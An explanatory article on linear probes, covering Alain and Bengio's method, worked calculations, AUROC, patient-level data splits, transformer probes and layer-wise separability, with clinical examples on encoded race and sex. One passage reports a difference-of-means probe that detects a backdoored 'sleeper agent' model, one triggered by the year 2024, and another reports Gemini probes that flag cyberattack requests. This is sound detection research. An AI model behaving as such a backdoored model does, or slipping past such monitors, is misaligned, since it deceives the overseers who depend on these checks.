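# Linear probes: reading what the layers of a neural network encode, from Alain and Bengio's method to patient characteristics in clinical models

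## Layers, activations and linear classifiers

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information its layers carry. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) described the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and researchers in medical imaging later used it to look for patient characteristics.

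Suppose a network learns to detect disease from chest X-rays. It is trained on images and disease labels, without being given any patient's race. The images might still differ faintly by race, and the network might have picked up the difference. Inspecting the X-rays would not show whether it had, because clinical experts cannot easily identify a patient's race from medical images (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021, *Reading Race*). The network's output would not show it either, because it is only a probability of disease. We therefore need a way to test whether the numbers the network computes between the image and the diagnosis encode the patient's race.

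In this literature, "sensitive attributes" are patient characteristics for which unequal treatment is a concern, usually race, sex and age. Some authors call them "protected attributes" or "protected characteristics". Race here means self-reported race. Banerjee and colleagues define racial identity as a social, political and legal construct and warn against confusing it with biological concepts such as genetic ancestry.

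### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network is a function composed of simpler functions. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in its section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, writes it as

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x))))

Here x is the input, written as a vector, or list of numbers. For an image, these are the brightness values of the pixels. Each function fᵢ is a layer that takes in one vector and returns another. The last layer is the output layer, and the ones before it are hidden layers.

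In a standard layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the bias, passed through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, a deep network could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

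The vector that a layer produces for one input is its activation for that input. The textbook has an example small enough to work through by hand. The input consists of three values x, y and z, each 0 or 1. The target is the value of y when x is 1, and the value of z when x is 0. The hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)  and  h₂ = max(0, −x + z)

The input (1, 1, 0) gives the activation (1, 0), and the input (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 1). The output layer computes −5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂ and converts the result to a probability, about 0.993 for both inputs. Both have the target 1, so both predictions are correct.

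Even this layer keeps some facts about the input and loses others. Four of the eight possible inputs produce the activation (0, 0), but x is 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so that activation does not determine x. The activation (1, 0) occurs only when x is 1. The hidden layer therefore encodes x for only some inputs, although the network does not output x.

Networks for medical images have the same structure but are much larger. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, study a DenseNet-121, a common image network, with outputs for 14 conditions. They divide it into a "backbone", which turns the X-ray into 1,024 numbers at the second-to-last layer, and a prediction layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers to score each condition. The 1,024 numbers have no predefined meanings,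 so nobody can look up which of them, if any, represents race.

Researchers call the activation from a chosen layer an embedding when they use it to represent the whole image. It is usually the last activation before the output. Its length depends on the network. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) use embeddings of 512 numbers from one image network and 768 from two others.

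### Training a model and reading a frozen one

Training changes the weights. The network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and the training procedure measures the error by comparing them with the correct labels. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The process repeats for many batches.

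Reading a model uses only the forward half of that process. The researcher freezes the model, meaning that its weights stay fixed, then passes images through it and records the activation at the chosen layer. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per number in the activation. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) pass chest X-rays through frozen networks, take the final-layer embedding, and rescale it so that each column has mean zero and standard deviation one. The researcher then looks for race or sex in the table without using the network again. With a linear probe, this means fitting a linear classifier to the table.

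The researcher freezes the disease-detection model's weights while training a classifier to predict race from its layers. If the weights could change, the layers might start to encode race because of the new training. A good result would then be weak evidence that the model had encoded race beforehand.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier makes its decision from a weighted sum. Given an activation h, it computes the score

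z = w · h + b

where w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and b is the bias. A score above zero means one class and a score below zero means the other.

Each activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the activation has numbers. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is always flat: a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane, in 1,024. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary and so sets its tilt, while the bias shifts the boundary without tilting it. Moving a point parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score. Two classes are linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other.

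The two classes in the textbook's small network are not linearly separable in terms of the raw inputs. The inputs (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) belong to class 1, while (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) belong to class 0. Each pair adds up to (1, 1, 1), so for any choice of weights and bias, the two scores in each pair have the same total. A linear classifier therefore cannot give positive scores to both class 1 inputs and negative scores to both class 0 inputs. The hidden layer maps all the class 0 inputs to (0, 0) and the class 1 inputs to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the output layer separates them with the line h₁ + h₂ = 0.5. Alain and Bengio observe more generally that the last layer of a deep classifier is a linear classifier, so the layers before it have to produce a representation that it can use.

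Logistic regression is a linear classifier that returns a probability. It feeds the score into the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, so the flat boundary is the set of points where the classifier gives both classes equal probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, classify a film review described by six numbers, such as its counts of positive and negative words. With their weights, the review's score is z = 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable.

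For more than two classes, the classifier keeps a separate weight vector and bias for each class and computes a score zₖ for every class k. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential exaggerates differences between scores. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The whole classifier is often written as softmax(Wh + b), where the rows of the matrix W are the weight vectors. For an activation of 1,024 numbers and three racial groups, the classifier has 3,072 weights and three biases.

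Fitting the classifier means choosing weights and biases that make the correct labels probable. The usual measure of failure on one example is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class c:

L = −ln p(c)

If the film review is favourable, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it is unfavourable, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is about 1.2. The loss is zero when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training minimizes the average loss over all examples.

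For logistic regression and softmax classifiers, this average loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If a linear classifier trained for long enough on fixed activations still fits the training data poorly, the cause is therefore the activations rather than the training. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and two training runs from different starting points can end up with quite different weights.

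### Training, validation and test sets

A classifier with thousands of weights can fit peculiarities of its training examples that may not appear in new data, so researchers divide the data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings that fitting does not determine, such as the size of each training step or the strength of a penalty on large weights. They measure final performance on the test set, which they must not use for any earlier choice.

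Medical data has to be split by patient, so that no patient appears in more than one set. Glocker and colleagues use a sample of 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients, about three each, from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They split it by patient into 76,205 scans for training, 12,673 for validation and 38,240 for testing.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much accuracy can be inflated when images of the same person appear in both the training and test sets. A brain scan consists of many flat slices, and several published studies had divided the slices at random, which put slices of one brain in both sets. Yagis and colleagues measured the effect by taking scans of 200 people and giving each person a random label, "Alzheimer's" or "healthy". The images then held no information about the labels, so a valid test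 should give 50% accuracy. Splitting by person gave about 50%, but splitting by slice gave about 96%, presumably because slices of one brain are so similar that the networks could match a test slice to a person from the training set.

This is particularly relevant to sensitive attributes such as self-reported race and sex. These are normally the same on every image of a patient, like the random labels in that experiment, so a classifier can get them right by recognizing the patient, even if the image contains no general sign of them. Failing to split data by patient is still a concern. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 systematic review of dental X-ray studies, could confirm such a split in only four of sixteen publications.

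### AUROC

Most of the medical studies report performance as AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. It is easy to compute by hand for a few cases. Suppose a classifier scores five patients for fluid around the lungs:

| Patient | Fluid present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.6 |
| C | no | 0.4 |
| D | yes | 0.3 |
| E | no | 0.2 |

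Three patients have the condition and two do not, so there are six pairs of one positive and one negative case. A and B each score above both C and E, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. D scores above E but below C, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positive cases above a threshold) against the false positive rate (the share of negative cases above it) as the threshold moves from high to low. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area under the curve equals a rank statistic, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts. AUROC can therefore be computed by counting the pairs in which a positive case scores above a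 negative one. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every positive case scores above every negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For an attribute with several categories, researchers often compute one AUROC per category, treating that category as positive and the rest as negative.

AUROC has an advantage over accuracy when groups differ in size. In the CheXpert sample, 78% of the scans are from White patients. A classifier that always answered "White" would be 78% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give every scan the same score and all its pairs would be ties.

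The AUROC also does not depend on the threshold, so it can hide differences in how many sick patients the classifier detects. Suppose a second group of five patients has the same conditions as A to E but half the scores. The order is the same, so the AUROC is again 0.83. But with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the classifier detects two of the three sick patients in the first group and none in the second.

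## The linear probe as Alain and Bengio defined it

A linear probe is a softmax classifier that takes the activation of one hidden layer as its input. Alain and Bengio write it as

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, and the weights W and biases b belong to the probe alone. The researcher fits them by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, as for any softmax classifier. The probe has no access to the image or to any other layer, so its predictions depend only on what h contains.

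With two classes the formula becomes simpler. The softmax probability of class 1 is

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀)))

With two classes, the softmax probability of one class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other class's score. This difference is itself a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, so a two-class probe needs only one weight vector and one bias, and amounts to logistic regression. For a numeric property such as age, researchers use linear regression instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, covers both cases with the formula g(Wh + b), where g is usually the softmax for classes and leaves Wh + b unchanged for a number.

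Alain and Bengio add that the concept makes sense only if the probe is the best possible linear classifier for its layer, or very close to it. Otherwise, one layer might appear to encode a property better than another only because its probe was trained longer. The condition is realistic because a linear probe's loss is convex. Several people had suggested multilayer probes, but Alain and Bengio thought these premature, partly because their loss would not be convex.

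Although the probe's loss is convex, no finite set of weights minimizes it if a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, because doubling the weights and biases that define that boundary always lowers the loss further. In that case, researchers stop the fitting early or add a penalty on large weights.

### One fitting step by hand

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. A probe for sex, with label 1 for female, currently has the weights (1.5, −1) and the bias −0.5. An X-ray with the activation (2, 1) gets the score

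z = 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5

and the sigmoid function turns this into a probability of about 0.82. The patient is female, so the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20.

To improve the probe, the fitting procedure computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. In logistic regression, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, the predicted probability minus the correct label. Here it is −0.18. A weight affects the score in proportion to the number it multiplies, so the gradient for the weights is (p − y)h, or (−0.36, −0.18). The gradient for the bias is −0.18. A step at a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of each value:

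w = (1.536, −0.982)  and  b = −0.482

The score rises to 1.61 and the probability to 0.83. The procedure repeats such steps until the loss stops improving.

### Blocking the gradient

The same calculation also gives a gradient for the activation, (p − y)w, or about (−0.27, 0.18). Ordinary training would pass this gradient back through the network's layers and adjust their weights to shift the activation in the opposite direction. At the same rate, the activation would move from (2, 1) to about (2.03, 0.98), and the original probe would score it 1.56 instead of 1.5. The result would improve because the model had started to encode sex more clearly, not because the probe had changed.

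Alain and Bengio therefore block the gradient between the probe and the model. They compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once, because a probe should measure the state of a layer without altering it. Activations pass from the model to the probe but gradients don't pass back, so their diagrams mark the connection with the symbol for a diode, which lets electric current through in only one direction.

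A programmer can block the probe's gradient from reaching the model with a "stop-gradient" instruction, which treats the activation as a constant, or by setting the training procedure to update only W and b. Blocking the gradient matters most when researchers attach probes to a model that is still learning. The model's weights change during training, so each probe describes the layer only at one training step. If researchers train the probe on saved activations from a finished model, the gradient cannot reach the model.

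The blocked gradient distinguishes a probe from the "auxiliary heads" of Inception, an image network. An auxiliary head is also a classifier attached to an intermediate layer, but its loss helps train the network. It is meant to change the layers below it, so its accuracy partly reflects its own influence on them.

### From images to a test result

The procedure starts with choosing a layer. What counts as a layer can be unclear, because one layer can involve several operations. In a network for recognizing handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every convolution (a step that applies the same small filter across the whole image), activation function and pooling step. They called this "a bit overzealous", but the network was small enough to make it easy.

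The researcher then runs labelled images through the frozen model and stores the activation for each. Fitting a probe takes many passes through the data, and storing the activations avoids rerunning the model on every pass. With ResNet-50, another common image network, Alain and Bengio processed about 100 images a second when they ran the model and about 6,000 a second when they read stored activations from a local drive. At those speeds, 50 passes through the 76,205 training scans in the CheXpert sample would take about ten and a half hours if the model ran on every pass. Running the model once and reading the stored activations 50 times would take about 23 minutes.

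The activations may be too large to use whole. At one point in Inception v3, the activation for a single image has 426,320 numbers. The network sorts images into 1,000 classes, so a probe at that point would need more than 426 million weights. Alain and Bengio give three ways to reduce the number of features, their term for the numbers in an activation.

The simplest way to reduce a probe's input is to pick a random subset of the features and use the same ones for every image. With Inception v3, Alain and Bengio had the most success with 1,000 random features per probe. This favours small layers, because a layer with 4,000 features keeps 25% of them while the one with 426,320 keeps about 0.2%. They saw no fair solution, but considered the comparison reasonable because 13 of their 17 probes were at points with more than 100,000 features.

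Another way is to project the activation onto fewer dimensions, so that each new feature is a weighted sum of all the old ones. But the projection's own weights may need more storage than the probe it is meant to shrink. Reducing 426,320 features to 100 takes about 43 million weights, while a two-class probe on the full activation needs only 426,320.

The last way suits convolutional layers, whose activations consist of many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one filter responds at each place in the image. Averaging each grid leaves one number per channel, so 100 channels of 50 by 50 numbers shrink from 250,000 features to 100. The average doesn't show where in the image the filter responded. DenseNet-121, the chest X-ray network described earlier, already includes this step, and each of its 1,024 numbers is the average of one channel.

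The researcher then fits the probe on the training set and, as with any classifier, judges it by its error on held-out images. For the digit network, Alain and Bengio used a validation set of 10,000 images to decide when to stop fitting, and reported the error on test images. For a 128-layer network, they plotted training error, which is weaker evidence of what a linear classifier could predict from new images.

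Finally, the researcher repeats the procedure with a new probe for each layer, and the results form a profile of the network from input to output. The number of probes grows quickly if the researcher also follows the model through training. Alain and Bengio trained an Inception model for two to three weeks, saved a copy every hour, and found that fitting about 20 probes to every copy was "absolutely impossible". Even two weeks of copies would have required more than 6,700 probes. They later reported results for four points in training instead.

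### The choice of labels

The definition doesn't require a probe to use the labels that the model was trained to predict. Alain and Bengio did use those labels when they probed trained networks, such as the ten digits or the 1,000 object classes. But they also ask more generally whether information about a given factor is present at a given point in the model. For a model that detects disease from X-rays, the factor could be the patient's race. The researcher would then need X-rays labeled by race, but not by disease.

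*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language research, makes this separation explicit. It calls the data used to train the model the "original" dataset and the data used to fit and test the probe the "probing" dataset. In its example, the model classifies whether a text is favourable, while the probe predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probe's performance depends on both datasets, the model and the type of probe. An AUROC for race therefore applies to one combination of these, and it could differ for the same model with X-rays from another hospital.

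Probes are useful for studying sensitive attributes because researchers can choose the labels. Barez and colleagues list auditing a model for encoded sensitive information among the appropriate uses of probing.

### Earlier methods

Researchers were fitting classifiers to internal activity before 2016, most prominently in neuroscience. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe a typical experiment. Participants in a scanner look at striped patterns with one of two orientations. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each. The researchers select a brain region, treat the signal from each voxel as one dimension, and fit a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict which pattern the participant saw. They test the classifier on scans left out of the fitting, and repeat the process until each part of the data has served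 once as the test set.

An early success of this approach shows how a weighted sum can be informative even when each of its terms is weak. A voxel in the primary visual cortex contains around 40,000 neurons with different preferred orientations, so researchers had assumed that these preferences would cancel out. Kamitani and Tong found that some voxels nevertheless had a slight bias towards one orientation, as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* recounts. A single voxel was not necessarily informative, but a linear classifier that combined the weak signals could identify the orientation. Similarly, a linear probe might predict race from 1,024 numbers even if each was almost useless alone. In *What Makes a Pattern?* (2012), Kragel, Carter and Huettel found that published brain-decoding studies had concentrated heavily on linear classifiers.

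In machine learning, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, had already compared the layers of trained networks by how easily a simple model could solve the task from each. Bengio was the journal's editor for their article. Their method starts from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. For each layer, Montavon and colleagues used the activations as the vectors and made a table of the similarity between every pair of examples. They extracted the table's main directions of variation, called principal components, kept the first d, fitted a linear model to them, and recorded its error, e(d).

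The curve of e(d) shows how complex a model has to be to solve the task from that layer. In their toy dataset, the error is 0.5 with one component, 0.25 with two or three, and zero with four. A better layer has a lower curve because it allows accurate prediction from fewer components.

A linear probe is simpler. It works directly on the activation, whereas the kernel components are nonlinear functions of the activation, and it gives one error per layer instead of a curve. It also scales better to large datasets, because the kernel method's table of similarities has one entry for every pair of examples. For the 76,205 training scans from CheXpert, the table would have 5.8 billion entries.

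Language researchers began predicting properties that the model had not been trained to output. Belinkov traces this work to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Adi, Kermany and colleagues applied the same approach to vectors that represent whole sentences. Their paper, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, appeared in August 2016, two months before Alain and Bengio's.

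Adi and colleagues used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to test whether a classifier could tell from a sentence's vector how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. For length, the classifier chose among eight ranges, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 20% of the time. With vectors from a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, accuracy was between 82% and 87%, given enough dimensions. With vectors made by averaging the embeddings of the words, it was between 45% and 65%.

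The second result surprised Adi and colleagues, because averaging does not obviously preserve the number of words. Their main explanation was that the values in word embeddings are spread around zero, so the average of many embeddings tends to be a shorter vector than the average of a few. They used a nonlinear classifier with a hidden layer. A linear probe might have done worse on the same vectors, because a vector's length is not a weighted sum of its entries.

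Alain and Bengio turned the existing practice of training a classifier on internal activity into a uniform way to follow a deep network. Their method trains a convex linear classifier at every layer, at any stage of the network's training, without affecting the model. They called these classifiers "probes". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit them with introducing linear probes, while Belinkov describes their paper as proposing, for image models, an idea that language researchers were developing at the same time.

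### Probes for transformers

The definition assumes that each layer produces one activation per input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many recent image models, divide the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small patches of an image. Each layer then produces one activation per token. To classify the whole input, a probe has to use the activation of one token, such as the last, or combine the activations of all tokens, which is called pooling.

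The simplest form is mean pooling. The probe computes a score for each of the n token activations x₁, …, xₙ and takes the average:

(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ = w · ((1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ)

The two sides are equal because the score is linear. Averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and then computing one score, so a mean-pooled probe is still a linear probe in Alain and Bengio's sense, with the average activation as h.

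Averaging can hide a signal that occurs in only a few tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to the language model Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones. For example, if one token scores 10 and all the others score −1, the mean in a prompt of 5 tokens is 1.2, and the probe detects the request. In a prompt of 100 tokens the mean is −0.89, and the probe misses it.

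One remedy is a moving average that gives half the weight to the current token's score and half to the running average of the tokens before it. The probe outputs the highest value this average reaches. In the long prompt, if the token with a score of 10 comes after many others, the average jumps from about −1 to 4.5, whereas the maximum of the raw scores would be 10. With a maximum, a single misleading token can cause a false alarm, and a longer prompt has more tokens that might do so.

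Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens matter. A second weight vector gives each token a relevance score, the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. They developed alternatives that take the maximum over tokens, or over weighted averages within windows of ten tokens. Their versions first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear probes, and a good result from one does not show that the property is linearly decodable.

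Another variant changes how the researcher finds the weights. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of examples with the property, averages those of examples without it, and subtracts:

u = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The score of a new activation is u · h. Once the researcher sets a threshold, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from a formula instead of step-by-step fitting. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues used it in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed u from a few pairs of prompts. In one pair, the assistant answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The pairs did not need to contain the trigger, yet the scores distinguished triggered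 from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to an unusually large difference between the two kinds of activation, which would be visible along many directions.

When the difference is smaller, the method can miss a property that a fitted probe would find, because it ignores how the activations vary within each group. Suppose two examples with the property have the activations (6, 5) and (−4, −5), and two without it have (4, 5) and (−6, −5). The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so u is (2, 0). The scores are 12 and −8 for the examples with the property, and 8 and −12 for those without, which gives an AUROC of only 0.75. The weights (1, −1) cancel the variation that the two numbers share, so both examples with the property score 1 and both without it score −1. Logistic regression would also separate the two groups perfectly.

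## How linear separability changes from layer to layer

Two classes are strictly either linearly separable or not, but real activations rarely meet the strict definition on new data, so researchers treat separability as a matter of degree. Alain and Bengio measure it by the share of images a linear probe misclassifies, with a lower error meaning that the classes are more separable at that layer. The error is informative only when compared with that of random guessing, which is 0.9 for ten equally common classes and 0.999 for a thousand.

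Another measure is what Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) call "classification capacity" in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* explains it as the largest number of object categories that a hyperplane (a flat boundary) can still separate with high probability when each whole category is randomly assigned to one of two sides.

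### Profiles of three image networks

Alain and Bengio's clearest result comes from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network consists mostly of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction r(x) to its input x. Researchers disagreed about whether the blocks only refine one representation or change it more fundamentally at some point. The three obvious candidates for such a point were the places where the grid of image positions shrinks and the number of channels doubles.

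Alain and Bengio fitted a probe for the 1,000 classes to the output of each of the 16 blocks, averaging every channel first, and measured the error on validation images:

| Blocks | Channels | Probe error at each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

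The error rises from 0.76 to 0.77 at the eighth block, one of the three candidates, and falls at every other block, including the other two candidates. There is little sign of a sudden change of representation in the profile.

More channels also give the probe more numbers, which could lower the error by itself. But the error also falls within each row of the table, where the number of channels is constant, most clearly from 0.77 to 0.51 in blocks 8 to 13. The value for the input is harder to compare because, if Alain and Bengio averaged its channels too, that probe had only three numbers per photograph, the average red, green and blue.

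Alain and Bengio also probed their small digit network before and after training it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Before training, when the weights were random, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. The ReLU turns random weighted sums of pixels into nonlinear features, which a linear classifier can't compute from the pixels itself. A falling error therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, so researchers use untrained networks as baselines.

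In the trained network, the probes' error on MNIST fell from each layer to the next, except for a small rise at the first fully connected layer, measured before its activation function. This rise is unsurprising because the values there are only weighted sums of the previous activation, so they contain no information that a linear probe couldn't already use.

The third network was Inception v3, also trained on ImageNet. At the start of training, all the probes had an error of about 100%, so the random layers gave no visible help on this harder task. After about two weeks, probe error fell very steadily from input to output. Alain and Bengio also wanted to know whether the auxiliary head was "leading training", meaning that it became accurate before the main output did. It was only slightly ahead, and they did not necessarily expect it to stay ahead until the end of training.

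### A network with an idle half

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a network to classify MNIST digits and deliberately made it far too deep for the task, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each. Such a network would normally fail to train. They added a skip connection, a direct link that carried the input past the first half of the layers.

With the skip connection, ordinary training worked, judging by the loss. Alain and Bengio expected the second half of the network to become useful first, but did not know whether the first half would eventually do so too. They could not tell from the loss, which measures only the final output.

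Alain and Bengio put probes along a digit-classification network with a long skip connection and checked them after 2,000 batches. The first half of the network carried no useful signal about the digits. Its weights were not zero, but the skip connection let the network solve the task without it, leaving what they call a "dead segment". They concluded that a loss can fall while a large part of the network contributes nothing, and that probes can reveal this during training. They did not conclude that skip connections are bad, since ResNet-50 has many short ones and shows the steadiest probe profile of all.

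### Separability as a by-product

Because the last layer is a linear classifier, training strongly favors linearly separable activations just before it. The loss does not directly depend on whether earlier layers are linearly separable, so Alain and Bengio regard any separability there as a by-product. The layers cannot add information about the image, because each one receives only the previous layer's output. They can only rearrange that information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

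This explains why the error is low at the end of the network, but not why it falls so evenly from layer to layer. A network could produce the same output even if its classes became linearly separable only in the last few layers. Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising and left its cause to later research.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, tried to describe the regularity with a formula. Their measure, "separation fuzziness", compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

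D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

SS_w is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means, and SS_b is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two equally large classes and an activation that is a single number, D is the variance within the classes divided by the variance between their means. If the means are 1 and −1 and the variance within each class is 0.5, D is 0.5. If the next layer moves the means to 2 and −2 and the variance within each class stays the same, D falls to 0.125.

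He and Su found that each layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

In a 20-layer network trained on small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. At that rate, about 2% of the original value would remain after 19 layers.

The law holds under narrower conditions than its name suggests. He and Su measured D on the training images, late in training, and chose, from several learning rates, the one whose results fit the law best. The pattern did not appear without batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. It was less clear in an 18-layer ResNet and does not seem to hold for the language model BERT.

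Even progress from layer to layer in separating the training images is also a poor guide to how well a network classifies new ones. He and Su trained a 20-layer network on 1,000 shrunken photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes. It fitted the law almost perfectly and classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on test images was only 23.85%. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) treats even progress as one of several possibilities. The shallow layers or the deep ones may contribute more to the separation, depending on how nonlinear the network is and how noisy its training is.

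### The tunnel effect

D can keep falling after the probe's error stops falling. Once a flat boundary separates two classes, the probe makes no errors on them, but D still falls if each class contracts around its mean. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that in some image networks, more than half the layers tighten classes that are already linearly separable.

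Masarczyk and colleagues trained several kinds of network on small photographs and attached a probe to every layer. In a 19-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to such a point the "extractor" and the rest the "tunnel". A harder task needs a longer extractor. In a 34-layer ResNet, the probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and at layer 29 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. When they added layers to a fully connected network, the extractor stayed the same length and the tunnel grew.

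In the tunnel, Alain and Bengio's accuracy curve levels off when probes predict the classes the network was trained on, but it can fall when they predict other classes. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and dropped from there on. Inside the tunnel, the number of directions in which the activations varied shrank to roughly the number of training classes. Differences between images were largely lost if they did not help distinguish the original ten classes.

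The earlier experiments used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how widely the tunnel effect holds, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network, they fitted probes to eight other datasets and divided the accuracy at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer. A ratio of 100% means there is no tunnel. Averaged over the eight datasets, the ratio was below 80% for 39 of the 64 networks and 95% or more for only four.

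The networks trained on CIFAR always had a tunnel, but more varied training shortened or removed it. More classes, larger images and augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies) all helped. Augmentation alone raised the average score from 64% to 78%. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s each had a weak one. So although Alain and Bengio found nearly unbroken improvement across the layers of a ResNet-50, this architecture can lose some accuracy in its last layers when the probe's labels come from a different dataset than the network's training data.

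### Middle layers of language models

Most language models learn to predict the next token, but researchers usually probe them for something else. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several language models on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. Skean, Arefin and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized in the training task.

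Skean and colleagues then probed five image transformers for the ImageNet classes. In four of them, accuracy rose until the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, it peaked in the middle layers. AIM is autoregressive, meaning that it learns to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it, just as most language models predict the next token. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training, rather than language itself, moves the best layer to the middle. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one image model. Their text results also include BERT, which is not autoregressive but showed the same advantage for middle layers.

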